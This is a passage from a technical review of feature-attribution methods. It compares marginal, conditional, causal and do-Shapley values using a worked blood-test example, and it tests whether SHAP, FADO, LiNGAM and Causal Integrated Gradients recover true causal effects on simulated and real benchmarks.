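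Later work confirms that it is difficult to edit one attribute of an image without changing others. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) gives the example of an edit that adds a smile but also changes the person's hair colour, and says that no automated metric can easily detect this. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) finds that a common way of making diffusion models follow an instruction more strongly can also exaggerate attributes that should stay the same. Its method reduces the problem by treating the attributes to be changed separately from the others.

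Some researchers now build benchmarks from such edits. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses an image editor to change one attribute of a photographed bird, such as its breast pattern, with a second photograph as a reference for the new pattern. It also removes objects from everyday scenes. These pictures are far more realistic than computer-drawn birds. But if the editor also alters the bird's beak slightly, the benchmark will attribute the effect of that change to the breast pattern.

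### Simulators that control every concept

Simulated images avoid this risk because the designer controls everything in them. *FunnyNodules* (2025) generates artificial lung nodules and lets the designer choose their attributes and the rule that links those attributes to a diagnosis. The nodules are not medically realistic, so results may not carry over to real scans.

*ICON decomposition*, the study that inserted a microscope lens into skin images, also uses a simulator called ToyBrains. It draws simple shapes whose position, colour and intensity depend on 16 attributes. Of 100 named concepts, 15 control one of these attributes each. The importance of a concept z for a layer of the network is the share of the layer's variance that comes from changing z:

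importance = Var(E[H | do(z)]) / Var(H),

where H stands for the layer's activations. The other 85 concepts have no effect on the picture, so their importance is exactly zero, even though 60 of them correlate with a concept that does affect it.

The researchers compared their method with seven others, measuring error from 0 for a perfect match with the correct importance to 1 for complete disagreement. In the layer just before the output, their method had an average error of 0.22, and the best alternative had 0.39. For the output itself, their method did no better than a standard regression measure, with an error of 0.15 compared with 0.14.

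This definition of importance can also miss concepts that matter, but in different cases from FunnyBirds. E[H | do(z)] averages over all values of the other concepts. If the output is an XOR of two balanced concepts, changing either one leaves the average the same, so both score zero. The causal concept effect has the same problem. Removing a single part from a single picture, as FunnyBirds does, would reveal that both concepts matter, but it misses parts that can replace each other.

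None of these interventions identifies what causes the real label. Removing a bird's tail from an image does not change the bird's species, however much it lowers a network's score. ToyBrains specifies the causes of the outcome separately from the causes of the picture. Three concepts affect the outcome but not the picture, so no network can respond to them and their correct importance is zero. Another 13 affect only the picture, and their correct importance is above zero wherever the network responds to them. A method with a perfect score on this benchmark would therefore assign zero importance to three real causes of the outcome, and could assign importance to 13 concepts that do not cause it.

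## What should a correlated feature that the model ignores receive?

The best predictor in the three-feature example subtracts the instrument's error N from the blood-test reading E and ignores C, the dose of virus. But C causes the infection and correlates with the model's output. For a patient with C = 1, E = 2 and N = 1, the Shapley value of C can be 0, 19/36, 1/2 or 1, depending on which published definition is used. Researchers disagree about which one to use.

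### Shapley values need a rule for missing features

A Shapley value starts from a function v(S), the value of knowing only the features in a set S. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S of other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 if S contains only one of them. The scores add up to the difference between the value when every feature is known and the value when none is.

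The formula does not specify v(S). For a model, v(S) should be the expected output when only the features in S are known, but a model cannot run on half a row of a table. The two most common rules for filling in the rest are

- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here x_S is the known values in the case being explained, and X_rest is the remaining features. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, illustrates the difference between the marginal and conditional rules with the rows of a dataset. The marginal rule takes every row, overwrites the known columns with the values from the case, and averages the model's outputs. The conditional rule averages only over rows that already have those values.

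The marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent. Suppose instead that X₁ and X₂ are linearly related with correlation ρ, that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model is f = βX₂. The marginal rule gives X₁ a score of 0. The conditional rule averages the change in expected output from learning x₁ over the two orders in which the features can be learned. Learning x₁ first changes the expected value of X₂ from 0 to ρx₁, and so the expected output from 0 to βρx₁. Learning x₁ after x₂ changes nothing. The ignored feature therefore gets a score of ½βρx₁, which is nonzero when β, ρ and x₁ are all nonzero.

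### The case for the marginal rule

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule. Conditional averages are hard to estimate, so they assumed independent features and used the marginal rule as an approximation. Other researchers then looked for better approximations of the conditional rule. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this was a mistake because the marginal rule was already the right one.

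In their example, two features are always equal, each being 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. When both are 1, the output is 1, compared with an average of ½. Under the conditional rule, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output by ½, because x₁ must then be 1 too. Learning x₂ after x₁ adds nothing. The score of x₂ is the average of these two contributions, ½ × (½ + 0) = ¼, which is the same as the score of x₁, although the model never uses x₂. Under the marginal rule, x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 0.

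Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal rule by separating the features of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into the model. The real features may cause one another, share a common cause or be effects of the target. The numbers entered into the model cause its output, whatever holds in the world. Setting some of them by hand leaves the others with their usual distribution, so for the model's inputs

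E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The right-hand side is the marginal rule, which is why many papers call it "interventional". The argument requires no knowledge of causal relationships in the world, so the resulting scores give no information about them.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules on linear models, using simulated data and a dataset of smartphone measurements of human activity. They took each feature's coefficient times its difference from the average as the correct score. For a linear model, this is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the conditional rule could not have scored better. The experiment shows how much the two rules' results differ, but not which rule is right.

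### Impossible inputs

In the binary example, the marginal rule evaluates the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the two features are always equal. In Rozenfeld's more familiar example, the features are a person's age and whether they have a driver's licence, and the marginal rule can combine an age below 16 with a licence. The training data contain no such person, so the model's output there may be meaningless, but it still counts towards the score.

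According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas, Jullum and Løland defended the conditional rule by arguing that evaluating a model outside the data distribution can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) attributes a similar objection to Frye and colleagues, who noted that the marginal rule tests the model on "impossible data points".

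A small extension of the binary example compares the models x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, which give identical outputs on every case that can occur. The scores below, for the case where both features are 1, show what each side gains and loses.

| Model | Marginal scores of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| x₂ | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| x₁x₂ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

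The conditional rule uses only the models' outputs for inputs that can occur, so it gives the models the same scores. This is reasonable if the data will always look as they do now. But the models would react differently if the sensor that records x₂ broke, and only the marginal scores show which model is in use.

Rozenfeld regards impossible inputs as a practical problem and the conditional rule as unsound in principle. With two features, the conditional score is the average of two causal scores, one that assumes the first feature causes the second and one that assumes the reverse. Rozenfeld concludes that the rule treats correlation as causation. This is a good objection if we read the score as a causal claim, but we can also read it as information about the output, measured by how much the expected output changes when we learn x₂. In the binary example, learning x₂ reveals the output.

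### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend the marginal rule for explaining a particular model and the conditional rule for studying the process that generated the data, and they support each recommendation with an experiment.

One experiment on the marginal rule used a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten of them were then set to the average, one after another, starting from the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result follows from the arithmetic, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds by the feature's coefficient times its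 distance from the average, which is the marginal Shapley value. The experiment confirms that marginal scores describe edits to the model's input, but it does not test whether an applicant who made the same changes in real life would be more likely to repay.

For the conditional rule, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random as causes and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Both rules found more of the 40 genes than a random ranking, and the conditional rule found more than the marginal one throughout the ranking.

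The lasso may keep a gene that is merely correlated with a cause in place of the cause. The marginal rule then gives the cause no credit, while the conditional rule gives it a share. Changing the model can have much the same effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features, the marginal rule also found more of the causes. Training the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

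All the genes in this experiment are possible causes of the drug response, and none is an effect of it, because the simulation computed the response from the genes. Spreading credit among correlated features can therefore help find causes. In a dataset that also contains effects of the outcome, the same rule also gives credit to those effects.

In the paper's third example, Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health data on 25,535 Americans. They did not give the model body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI among the features to score, the conditional rule gave it some of the credit and lowered the scores of the others. This could help an auditor check whether a model depends indirectly on a protected attribute that its developers removed, though Chen and colleagues accept that a simple correlation analysis could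 also detect this. The example also shows that conditional scores depend on which features someone chooses to include, even if the model stays the same.

According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion from the dispute, that the existence of two rules is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values as feature attributions. Each rule does have a serious defect, since one credits features that the model ignores and the other relies on outputs for cases that cannot occur. Chen and colleagues reply that each rule is meaningful in the right context, but this answers the objection only for users who know which question they are asking and which rule their software uses.

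### Why the features are correlated

Neither rule takes account of the reason for a correlation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use a rule that does:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

This looks like the left-hand side of the equation from Janzing and colleagues, but here someone sets the features in the world rather than at the model's input. Setting a feature this way changes the features it causes but not its causes.

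The table applies the three rules to the earlier model f = βX₂ and gives the score of the ignored feature X₁.

| Reason for the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0 | ½βρx₁ | ½βρx₁ |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | ½βρx₁ | 0 |
| Both have a common cause | 0 | ½βρx₁ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | ½βρx₁ | ½βρx₁ |

An ignored feature receives credit under the causal rule only if changing it in the world would change the model's output through another feature. Heskes and colleagues call this an indirect effect. Marginal scores contain only direct effects.

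They illustrate the difference with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. The marginal scores are nearly the same for both days and give almost all the credit to temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Because the season affects the temperature, the causal scores divide the credit between the two and so explain the two days differently.

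Heskes and colleagues argue that people prefer such explanations because they compare an event with what would be normal in the circumstances. They cite psychological theory for this but did not test their scores on users. Their method needs at least a rough causal order of the features, and a judgement about whether features at the same stage affect each other or share a cause.

Frye and colleagues had proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional rule but average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. If X₁ causes X₂, the ignored feature then receives βρx₁, twice its causal score. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric values to measure the importance of genes. But adding a causal arrow that has no effect can change the scores sharply. When a model computes the XOR of two independent coin flips and outputs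 1, each feature normally scores ¼. Heskes and colleagues show that declaring that the first feature comes before the second changes the scores to 0 and ½.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

All the rules so far explain the model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, explain the outcome itself. Their do-Shapley values use

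v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

A video-streaming company, for example, might want to know how sales calls, discounts and software bugs affect whether customers stay. The company needs data and a causal graph to answer this, because it cannot rerun customers' behaviour with different inputs as it could a program.

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. One is that a feature must score zero if setting it never changes the outcome, whichever other features one also sets. Another is that the scores add up to the expected outcome after setting all the features, taking the average outcome as zero. The definition assumes the outcome comes last in the causal order, so no feature can be an effect of it. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, note that features with no causal path to the outcome score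 zero, which extends the definition to data that include effects of the outcome.

Hidden confounders can make do-Shapley values impossible to estimate from observational data, even when the causal graph is correct. Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of setting each feature on its own can be estimated, the effects of setting several at once can be too, so it is enough to check the single-feature effects.

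Witter and colleagues treat "do-Shapley" and "causal Shapley" as two names for the same value. Martin and Haufe point out that do-Shapley uses the outcome Y while causal Shapley uses the model's output f, and that this matters when a feature is an effect of the target. In their breakfast example, both breakfast and blood glucose have a do-Shapley value of zero, because neither causes diabetes in their model. The causal Shapley values of the prediction still make a large breakfast look protective.

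### One patient under four rules

The patient with C = 1, E = 2 and N = 1 shows all these differences. The model's output for this patient is f = E − N = 1, and its average output is 0. The table gives v(S) for every set S of known features.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal, for the output | do-Shapley, for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
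| E | 2 | 4/3 | 2 | 0 |
| N | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C and E | 2 | 3/2 | 2 | 1 |
| C and N | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E and N | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal value function v, adding E to any set raises v by 2, adding N lowers it by 1, and adding C leaves it unchanged. E therefore scores 2, N scores −1 and C scores 0.

**Conditional.** The model recovers Y exactly, so v is the expected severity given what is known. A reading of E = 2 alone suggests a severity of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, because the covariance of Y and E is 2 and the variance of E is 3. If C = 1 is also known, U and N must add up to 1. They vary equally, so each is expected to be ½, and the expected severity is 1 + ½ = 3/2. The score of C is

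1/3 × (1 − 0) + 1/6 × (3/2 − 4/3) + 1/6 × (1 − 0) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = 19/36.

**Causal, for the output.** Setting C to 1 in the world raises the test reading by 1 on average, and the output with it. Setting E to 2 means forcing the test to read 2, whatever the patient's condition. The output is then 2 − N, or 2 on average. The score of E is

1/3 × (2 − 0) + 1/6 × (2 − 1) + 1/6 × (1 − 0) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = 1.

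Applied to the outcome, do-Shapley gives C a score of 1 and gives E and N a score of 0 each. Setting C to 1 raises the expected severity by 1, regardless of what else is set. Setting the test result or the instrument's error to any value has no effect on the infection.

| Rule | C | E | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Conditional | 19/36 ≈ 0.53 | 25/36 ≈ 0.69 | −8/36 ≈ −0.22 |
| Causal, for the output | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
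| do-Shapley, for the outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rules all give E the highest score, although E has no effect on Y. The causal rule does so because it identifies causes of the prediction. Its result is the most surprising of the three, since its name and its use of do() suggest that it identifies causes of the illness. Tampering with the blood test would change the model's output but leave the patient just as sick. A causal Shapley value of 1 for E is therefore correct about the model, but a doctor would be wrong to treat it as a reason to lower the reading.

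The causal rule also includes an indirect effect of N that the marginal rule omits. In the decomposition that Heskes and colleagues use, N has a direct effect of −1, because the model subtracts it, and an indirect effect of +½, because a larger instrument error also raises the reading. C's whole score of ½ is indirect.

All four sets of scores add up to 1, but the do-Shapley scores do so only by coincidence. If the patient's other risk factors U were 1 instead of 0, the reading would be 3 and the prediction 2. C would still have a do-Shapley value of 1, and the rest of the patient's illness would not be attributed to any feature.

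Of the four rules, only do-Shapley gives N the score of zero that the statistical association property requires. It also gives E zero, although E is associated with the infection. The cc-Shapley values of Martin and Haufe credit E but not N, with scores of 1 for C, 25/36 for E and 0 for N. These scores add up to more than the prediction, which Martin and Haufe accept as a consequence of observing the scored feature while setting the others by intervention.

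*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out when changing a model's input reveals the direct causes of an outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, the data must reflect the causal graph, no relevant variable may be missing, and no feature may be an effect of the outcome. E breaks the last condition. Without E, the best predictor is f = C, and the marginal scores of C and N are 1 and 0, the same as their do-Shapley values. The scores match even though U is missing, because U is independent of the features. However, removing E raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1.

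### How recent papers and software state the choice

Sarpong and Commey write in their July 2026 taxonomy that the choice of v(S) is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. They say the marginal rule measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, while the conditional rule measures how the expected prediction changes when one observes the feature. They advise every paper to name the rule it uses, and they recommend the marginal rule for discovering mechanisms, provided that one can change the features independently. That recommendation needs care in the case of the blood test, because changing the model's inputs one at a time would identify E and N as the mechanism of the infection.

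*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) likewise treats each choice of v(S) as defining a different kind of Shapley value. Other papers use the same name for different kinds. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP apply the marginal rule by default, while the packages shapr and xplainfi also offer conditional estimates. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026), however, defines SHAP by the conditional rule. A reader who sees only the word "SHAP" therefore cannot tell whether an ignored feature would have scored zero.

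The word "interventional" is similarly confusing. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) explains that the marginal rule is a special case of the interventional rule, in which the intervention applies only to the model's inputs. Bucur (2025), who developed causal Shapley values with Heskes and colleagues, recommends the interventional distribution for explaining the causal process behind the data. Someone who therefore chose the "interventional" option in common software would get the marginal rule, which leaves that process out. Even with the causal rule, E would receive credit unless they explained the outcome instead of the prediction.

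Changing the rule may not make rankings more stable either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated features play symmetrical causal roles, equally good models can also rank them differently under the conditional rule. In the binary example, both features score ¼ under that rule, so a small estimation error can put either one first. The paper also reports unstable rankings in experiments with two settings of the SHAP software, but notes that these tested the software's interventional mode and are not a definitive test of the conditional rule.

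## Do attributions recover causes in tabular data?

People who compute SHAP scores usually have a table and a fitted model, but no causal graph. They may still hope that the scores show what to change to get a different outcome, which is one of the purposes Haufe and colleagues list for attributions. Researchers can test whether the scores do this by using simulated tables, because the designer of the simulation can compute the true effect of every feature.

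### Computing true effects with a simulator

The simulator has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and random noise. To intervene on a feature, the designer replaces its equation with a fixed value, runs the rest of the program as before, and averages the target over many runs. In the blood-test example, replacing E = Y + N with E = 5 leaves the infection Y unchanged, because the equation for Y does not use E. Replacing the random dose C with a fixed dose does change Y.

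Flaxman and colleagues divide the contrast described earlier, between do(Xᵢ = +1) and do(Xᵢ = −1), by the standard deviation of the target, σ_Y. They call the result the feature intervention effect, τ.

When the equations are linear, we can calculate the effect from their coefficients without simulation. Suppose raising X₁ by 1 raises X₂ by 2 and directly lowers Y by 4, while raising X₂ by 1 raises Y by 3. The effect through X₂ is 2 × 3 = 6, so the total effect of X₁ is 6 − 4 = 2. The feature intervention effect is twice this total effect, multiplied by σ_X/σ_Y to convert the units. If nothing else links the feature to the target, the feature intervention effect also equals twice their correlation.

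The definition can miss real effects. If Y = X² plus noise, setting X to +1 or −1 gives the same average Y, so τ is zero even though X affects Y. Flaxman and colleagues looked for relationships with a similar shape in five real datasets and found them in only 3 of 149 features.

### Five small causal structures

The simplest comparison uses five structures with two or three variables each, in 50 versions with random coefficients. The table doubles the correlations to put them on the scale of τ. The SHAP scores are global scores for a tree-based model, with signs taken from the correlations. FADO, the paper's own method, is a neural network that estimates the effects from the data alone.

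| Structure | Feature | True effect | Correlation, doubled | Regression | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause: X₁ → Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Confounded feature: Z → X₁, Z → Y | X₁ | 0 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mediator: X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Mediator: X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Effect of the target: Y → X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
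| Collider: X₁ → K ← Y | K | 0 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP gives almost the same score to a direct cause, an effect of the target and a collider. A user cannot tell from the scores that only the direct cause is worth changing.

SHAP handles the confounded feature well, because the model has the confounder Z as an input and X₁ adds little to its predictions. But SHAP gives X₁ almost no credit when its large effect on Y passes entirely through the mediator X₂, because a model with X₂ as an input can predict Y without X₁. Regression also underrates X₁ in this case. It overrates the collider more than plain correlation does, because it uses X₁ to remove noise from K, just as the blood-test model uses N.

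FADO separates causes from non-causes in all five structures, but it credits the direct cause with only half its true effect. Flaxman and colleagues warn that FADO is better at ranking features than at estimating the size of their effects.

### SHAP against plain correlation

The larger comparison used 500 simulated systems for each of eight settings. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects, where 1 is perfect. LiNGAM infers the causal graph from the data and then computes the effects.

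| Simulated systems | SHAP | Permutation importance | Correlation | Regression | LiNGAM | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise, 5 features | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Linear, non-normal noise, 5 features | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Linear, non-normal noise, 8 features | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Linear, non-normal noise, 13 features | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
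| Polynomial equations | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Neural-network equations | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Continuous and binary features | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

Plain correlation with the target matched SHAP in one setting and beat it in the other seven. Mediators may explain this, because correlation gives full credit to a cause that acts through another feature, while SHAP gives that credit to the feature closest to the target. SHAP's scores also fall as the number of features grows, probably because more causes then act through other features.

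FADO's high scores should be read with more caution because it was trained on simulated tables with known effects, drawn from the same eleven families of causal systems as the test tables. No other method had this advantage. When Flaxman and colleagues instead simulated outcomes from the columns of three real datasets, FADO's correlation with the true effects was only 0.48 to 0.70. Regression did slightly better than FADO in the two linear settings of this test and much worse in the other three.

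Wide tables are also difficult. A version of FADO trained on up to 64 columns scored 0.82 with 15 columns, 0.62 with 32 and 0.36 with 64. It did better on wide tables in which each variable had few causes.

### Effects that the data cannot reveal

FADO's lowest score in the table, 0.79, is for linear systems with normal noise, mostly because many effects in these systems are not identifiable from the data. An effect is identifiable if every causal system that could have produced the data gives it the same value.

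Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.6. The data could come from Y = 0.6X + noise or X = 0.6Y + noise. Both produce the same distribution, but the feature intervention effect of X is 1.2 in the first case and 0 in the second. The table gives the mean squared error of three ways of guessing this effect.

| Estimate | Error if X causes Y | Error if Y causes X |
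|---|---|---|
| Twice the correlation | 0.00 | 1.44 |
| Always 0 | 1.44 | 0.00 |
| The average of the two possible effects, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

No method that uses only the data can guarantee an error below 0.36 in both cases, however many rows it has. FADO's target is the average effect, weighted by how common each kind of system was in its training. This keeps the expected error low, but 0.6 is not the true effect in either system.

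Noise that is not normally distributed can reveal the causal direction. Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be X plus independent noise that is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. Subtracting X from Y leaves the noise, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. The remainder, X − Y/2, is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. It depends on Y, so no linear equation with independent noise could have produced X from Y.

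LiNGAM relies on this asymmetry. It assumes linear equations, independent non-normal noise, no causal loops and no hidden confounders. When these assumptions hold, it scores almost perfectly and beats FADO, by a clear margin with 13 features. With neural-network equations, its score falls to 0.31, below that of plain correlation.

Data with normal noise can still reveal some causal directions. In the blood-test example, N and Y are independent, but both correlate with E. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that cancel exactly, E must be an effect of both, so changing E would not change the infection. But the data do not show whether C causes Y or Y causes C, so the effect of the virus dose could be 1.41 or 0. This partial information helps explain how FADO can beat correlation even with normal noise.

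*Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* computes causal Shapley values for each graph that fits the data and gives the user a list instead of an average. A user who sees scores of 1.2 and 0 knows that the causal direction is unsettled, which an average of 0.6 would hide.

### Columns designed to look like causes

Flaxman and colleagues also added decoys, columns that have no effect on the outcome but that a method might mistake for causes. They simulated the outcome from columns of a real study with 4,802 rows. The decoys were proxies, which correlate with a true cause, leaks, which are computed from the outcome, and confounders' children, which are noisy copies of a hidden confounder. The correct score for every decoy is 0. The table shows the range of average absolute scores across the settings.

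| Decoy | FADO | Correlation, doubled | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.00–0.01 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Proxy | 0.18–0.53 | 0.51–0.96 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Leak | 0.35–1.12 | 1.93–1.99 | 1.04–1.86 |
| Confounder's child | 0.34–0.81 | 0.55–1.14 | 0.06–0.37 |

Regression is much better than FADO on proxies because it estimates what a column adds when the others stay fixed, and a proxy adds nothing once the true cause is in the table. The paper's remark that FADO gives proxies scores of zero does not fit these numbers. FADO is best on leaks, but its scores there are still far from zero. Regression fails on leaks because a leak is a copy of the outcome and contains information that the causes do not.

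### A marketing trial and a light tunnel

A randomised trial gives a true effect without a simulator. In the Hillstrom experiment, a retailer randomly chose which customers would receive an e-mail about men's clothing and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added decoy columns to data on 42,613 customers and ran the methods without specifying which column was the treatment. They ran DR-Learner, a standard estimator of treatment effects, on each column in turn. SHAP's scores are on a different scale, so only their order is comparable.

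| Column | Correct effect | SHAP | DR-Learner | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of the outcome | 0 | 3.67 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| E-mail (the real treatment) | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Proxy for the e-mail | 0 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Three noise columns | 0 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

All three methods ranked the leak far above everything else. Flaxman and colleagues had defined success as matching the e-mail's effect in sign and size and giving the decoys roughly zero. FADO met this standard only for the noise columns. Its estimate for the e-mail was closer to zero than its estimates for pure noise, and the confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.09 excludes the trial's result. Flaxman and colleagues attribute this to FADO's tendency to underestimate effects, but that would not explain why it gave the leak such a large effect. SHAP ranked the e-mail third, though barely above the noise.

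FADO looks better on 124 other randomised trials, where its estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. CausalPFN, a network designed to estimate treatment effects, reached 0.96. But randomisation ensures that nothing affects both the treatment and the outcome, so comparing the two groups is already enough to estimate the effect. These trials therefore do not test whether a method can distinguish causation from correlation.

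The light tunnel is a harder test. It is a physical device with lights that researchers can adjust independently and sensors that only record what happens. Some sensors correlate strongly with the outcome, a light reading, but do not affect it.

| Column | Measured effect | Correlation, doubled | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light | 1.70 | 1.58 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Green light | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
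| Red light | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Infrared sensor | 0 | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Current sensor | 0 | 1.35 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

According to the paper's text, SHAP ranks the infrared sensor highest, but the paper's figures put that sensor third for SHAP, behind blue and green light, and first for FADO. Across all ten columns the paper lists, the correlation with the measured effects works out at 0.97 for SHAP, 0.57 for plain correlation and 0.44 for FADO.

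This is one device with ten columns, so it doesn't overturn the results on thousands of simulated systems. But it shows that SHAP can rank causes well when the model's inputs include the causes themselves and no column is an effect of the outcome. However, FADO's estimates for the misleading sensors were also among the least stable when the researchers resampled the rows, so a user who checked stability could have seen a reason not to trust them.

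### Sending credit back to earlier causes

An attribution method can use a causal graph if the user already has one. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts Integrated Gradients so that a feature also receives credit for its effect on other features. The method (CIG) predicts each feature from its direct causes and moves the credit for the predictable part to those causes.

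For a blood-test patient with C = 1, N = 1 and U = 1, the reading E is 3 and the model's output E − N is 2. With a baseline of zero, ordinary Integrated Gradients gives 3 to E, −1 to N and 0 to C. In the feature graph, C and N both affect E, and the best prediction of E from them is C + N = 2. CIG therefore moves one unit of credit from E to C and another from E to N, which makes the scores 1 for C, 0 for N and 1 for E.

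C and N now have the scores that their effects on the infection justify. But E, which has no effect on the infection, still gets the credit for U, the risk factors missing from the table, because CIG, like causal Shapley values, explains the model's output.

The paper's synthetic benchmark cannot expose this error because Michiels and colleagues computed the target from the features, so no feature was an effect of the target. They trained a lasso and defined the correct attribution for each feature as the effect that setting its value has on the lasso's output. For features not caused by other features, CIG's ranking matched the correct one almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did almost as well but took hours instead of minutes, and ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse. Both causal methods received the true equations linking the features, so the result shows how well they use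 causal knowledge but doesn't test whether they can find it.

The two biological tests instead measure how well attributions identify regulators, the genes that drive changes in other genes. In the first, a network uses gene activity to predict how much simulated time has passed in a developing cell. CIG was best at finding the regulators. In the second, a network predicts from real measurements whether a cell was exposed to interferon, a protein that triggers an immune response. CIG ranked the responding regulators higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients and a neural-network version of SHAP did, but those two were better at finding the genes whose activity had changed most.

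But altering a gene does not change how much time has passed, or whether someone has already added interferon to the cell. The feature intervention effect of every gene on these targets is therefore zero. A method scores well on these benchmarks by finding genes upstream of other genes, and CIG uses a map of which genes regulate which. Biologists may well want to know which genes are upstream. Michiels and colleagues checked that CIG's scores reflect both the map and the changes in each cell. They also found that removing or reversing links in the map made the results worse, while adding false links did little harm.

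### Can insertion scores test a causal claim?

*Causal SHAP* (Ng et al., 2025) learns the causal graph from the data instead of requiring the user to supply it. Real data rarely come with known causal effects, so it is tempting to evaluate such a method with an insertion score. This test sets all features to their averages, then restores them in the attribution's order of importance. An attribution scores higher if the model's output quickly approaches its original value.

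The blood-test model shows what this would reward. With every feature at its average, the mean squared difference from the original output is 2.

| Order of restoring | After one feature | After two | After three | Average (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, N, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C, E, N | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The model does not use C, so restoring C does not change the output, and the attribution that ranks C, the only cause, first gets the worse score. Retraining the model at each step would not help, because the test would then measure how informative the features are, as ROAR does, and E is more informative than C. A good insertion score is not evidence that a causal method has found causes.

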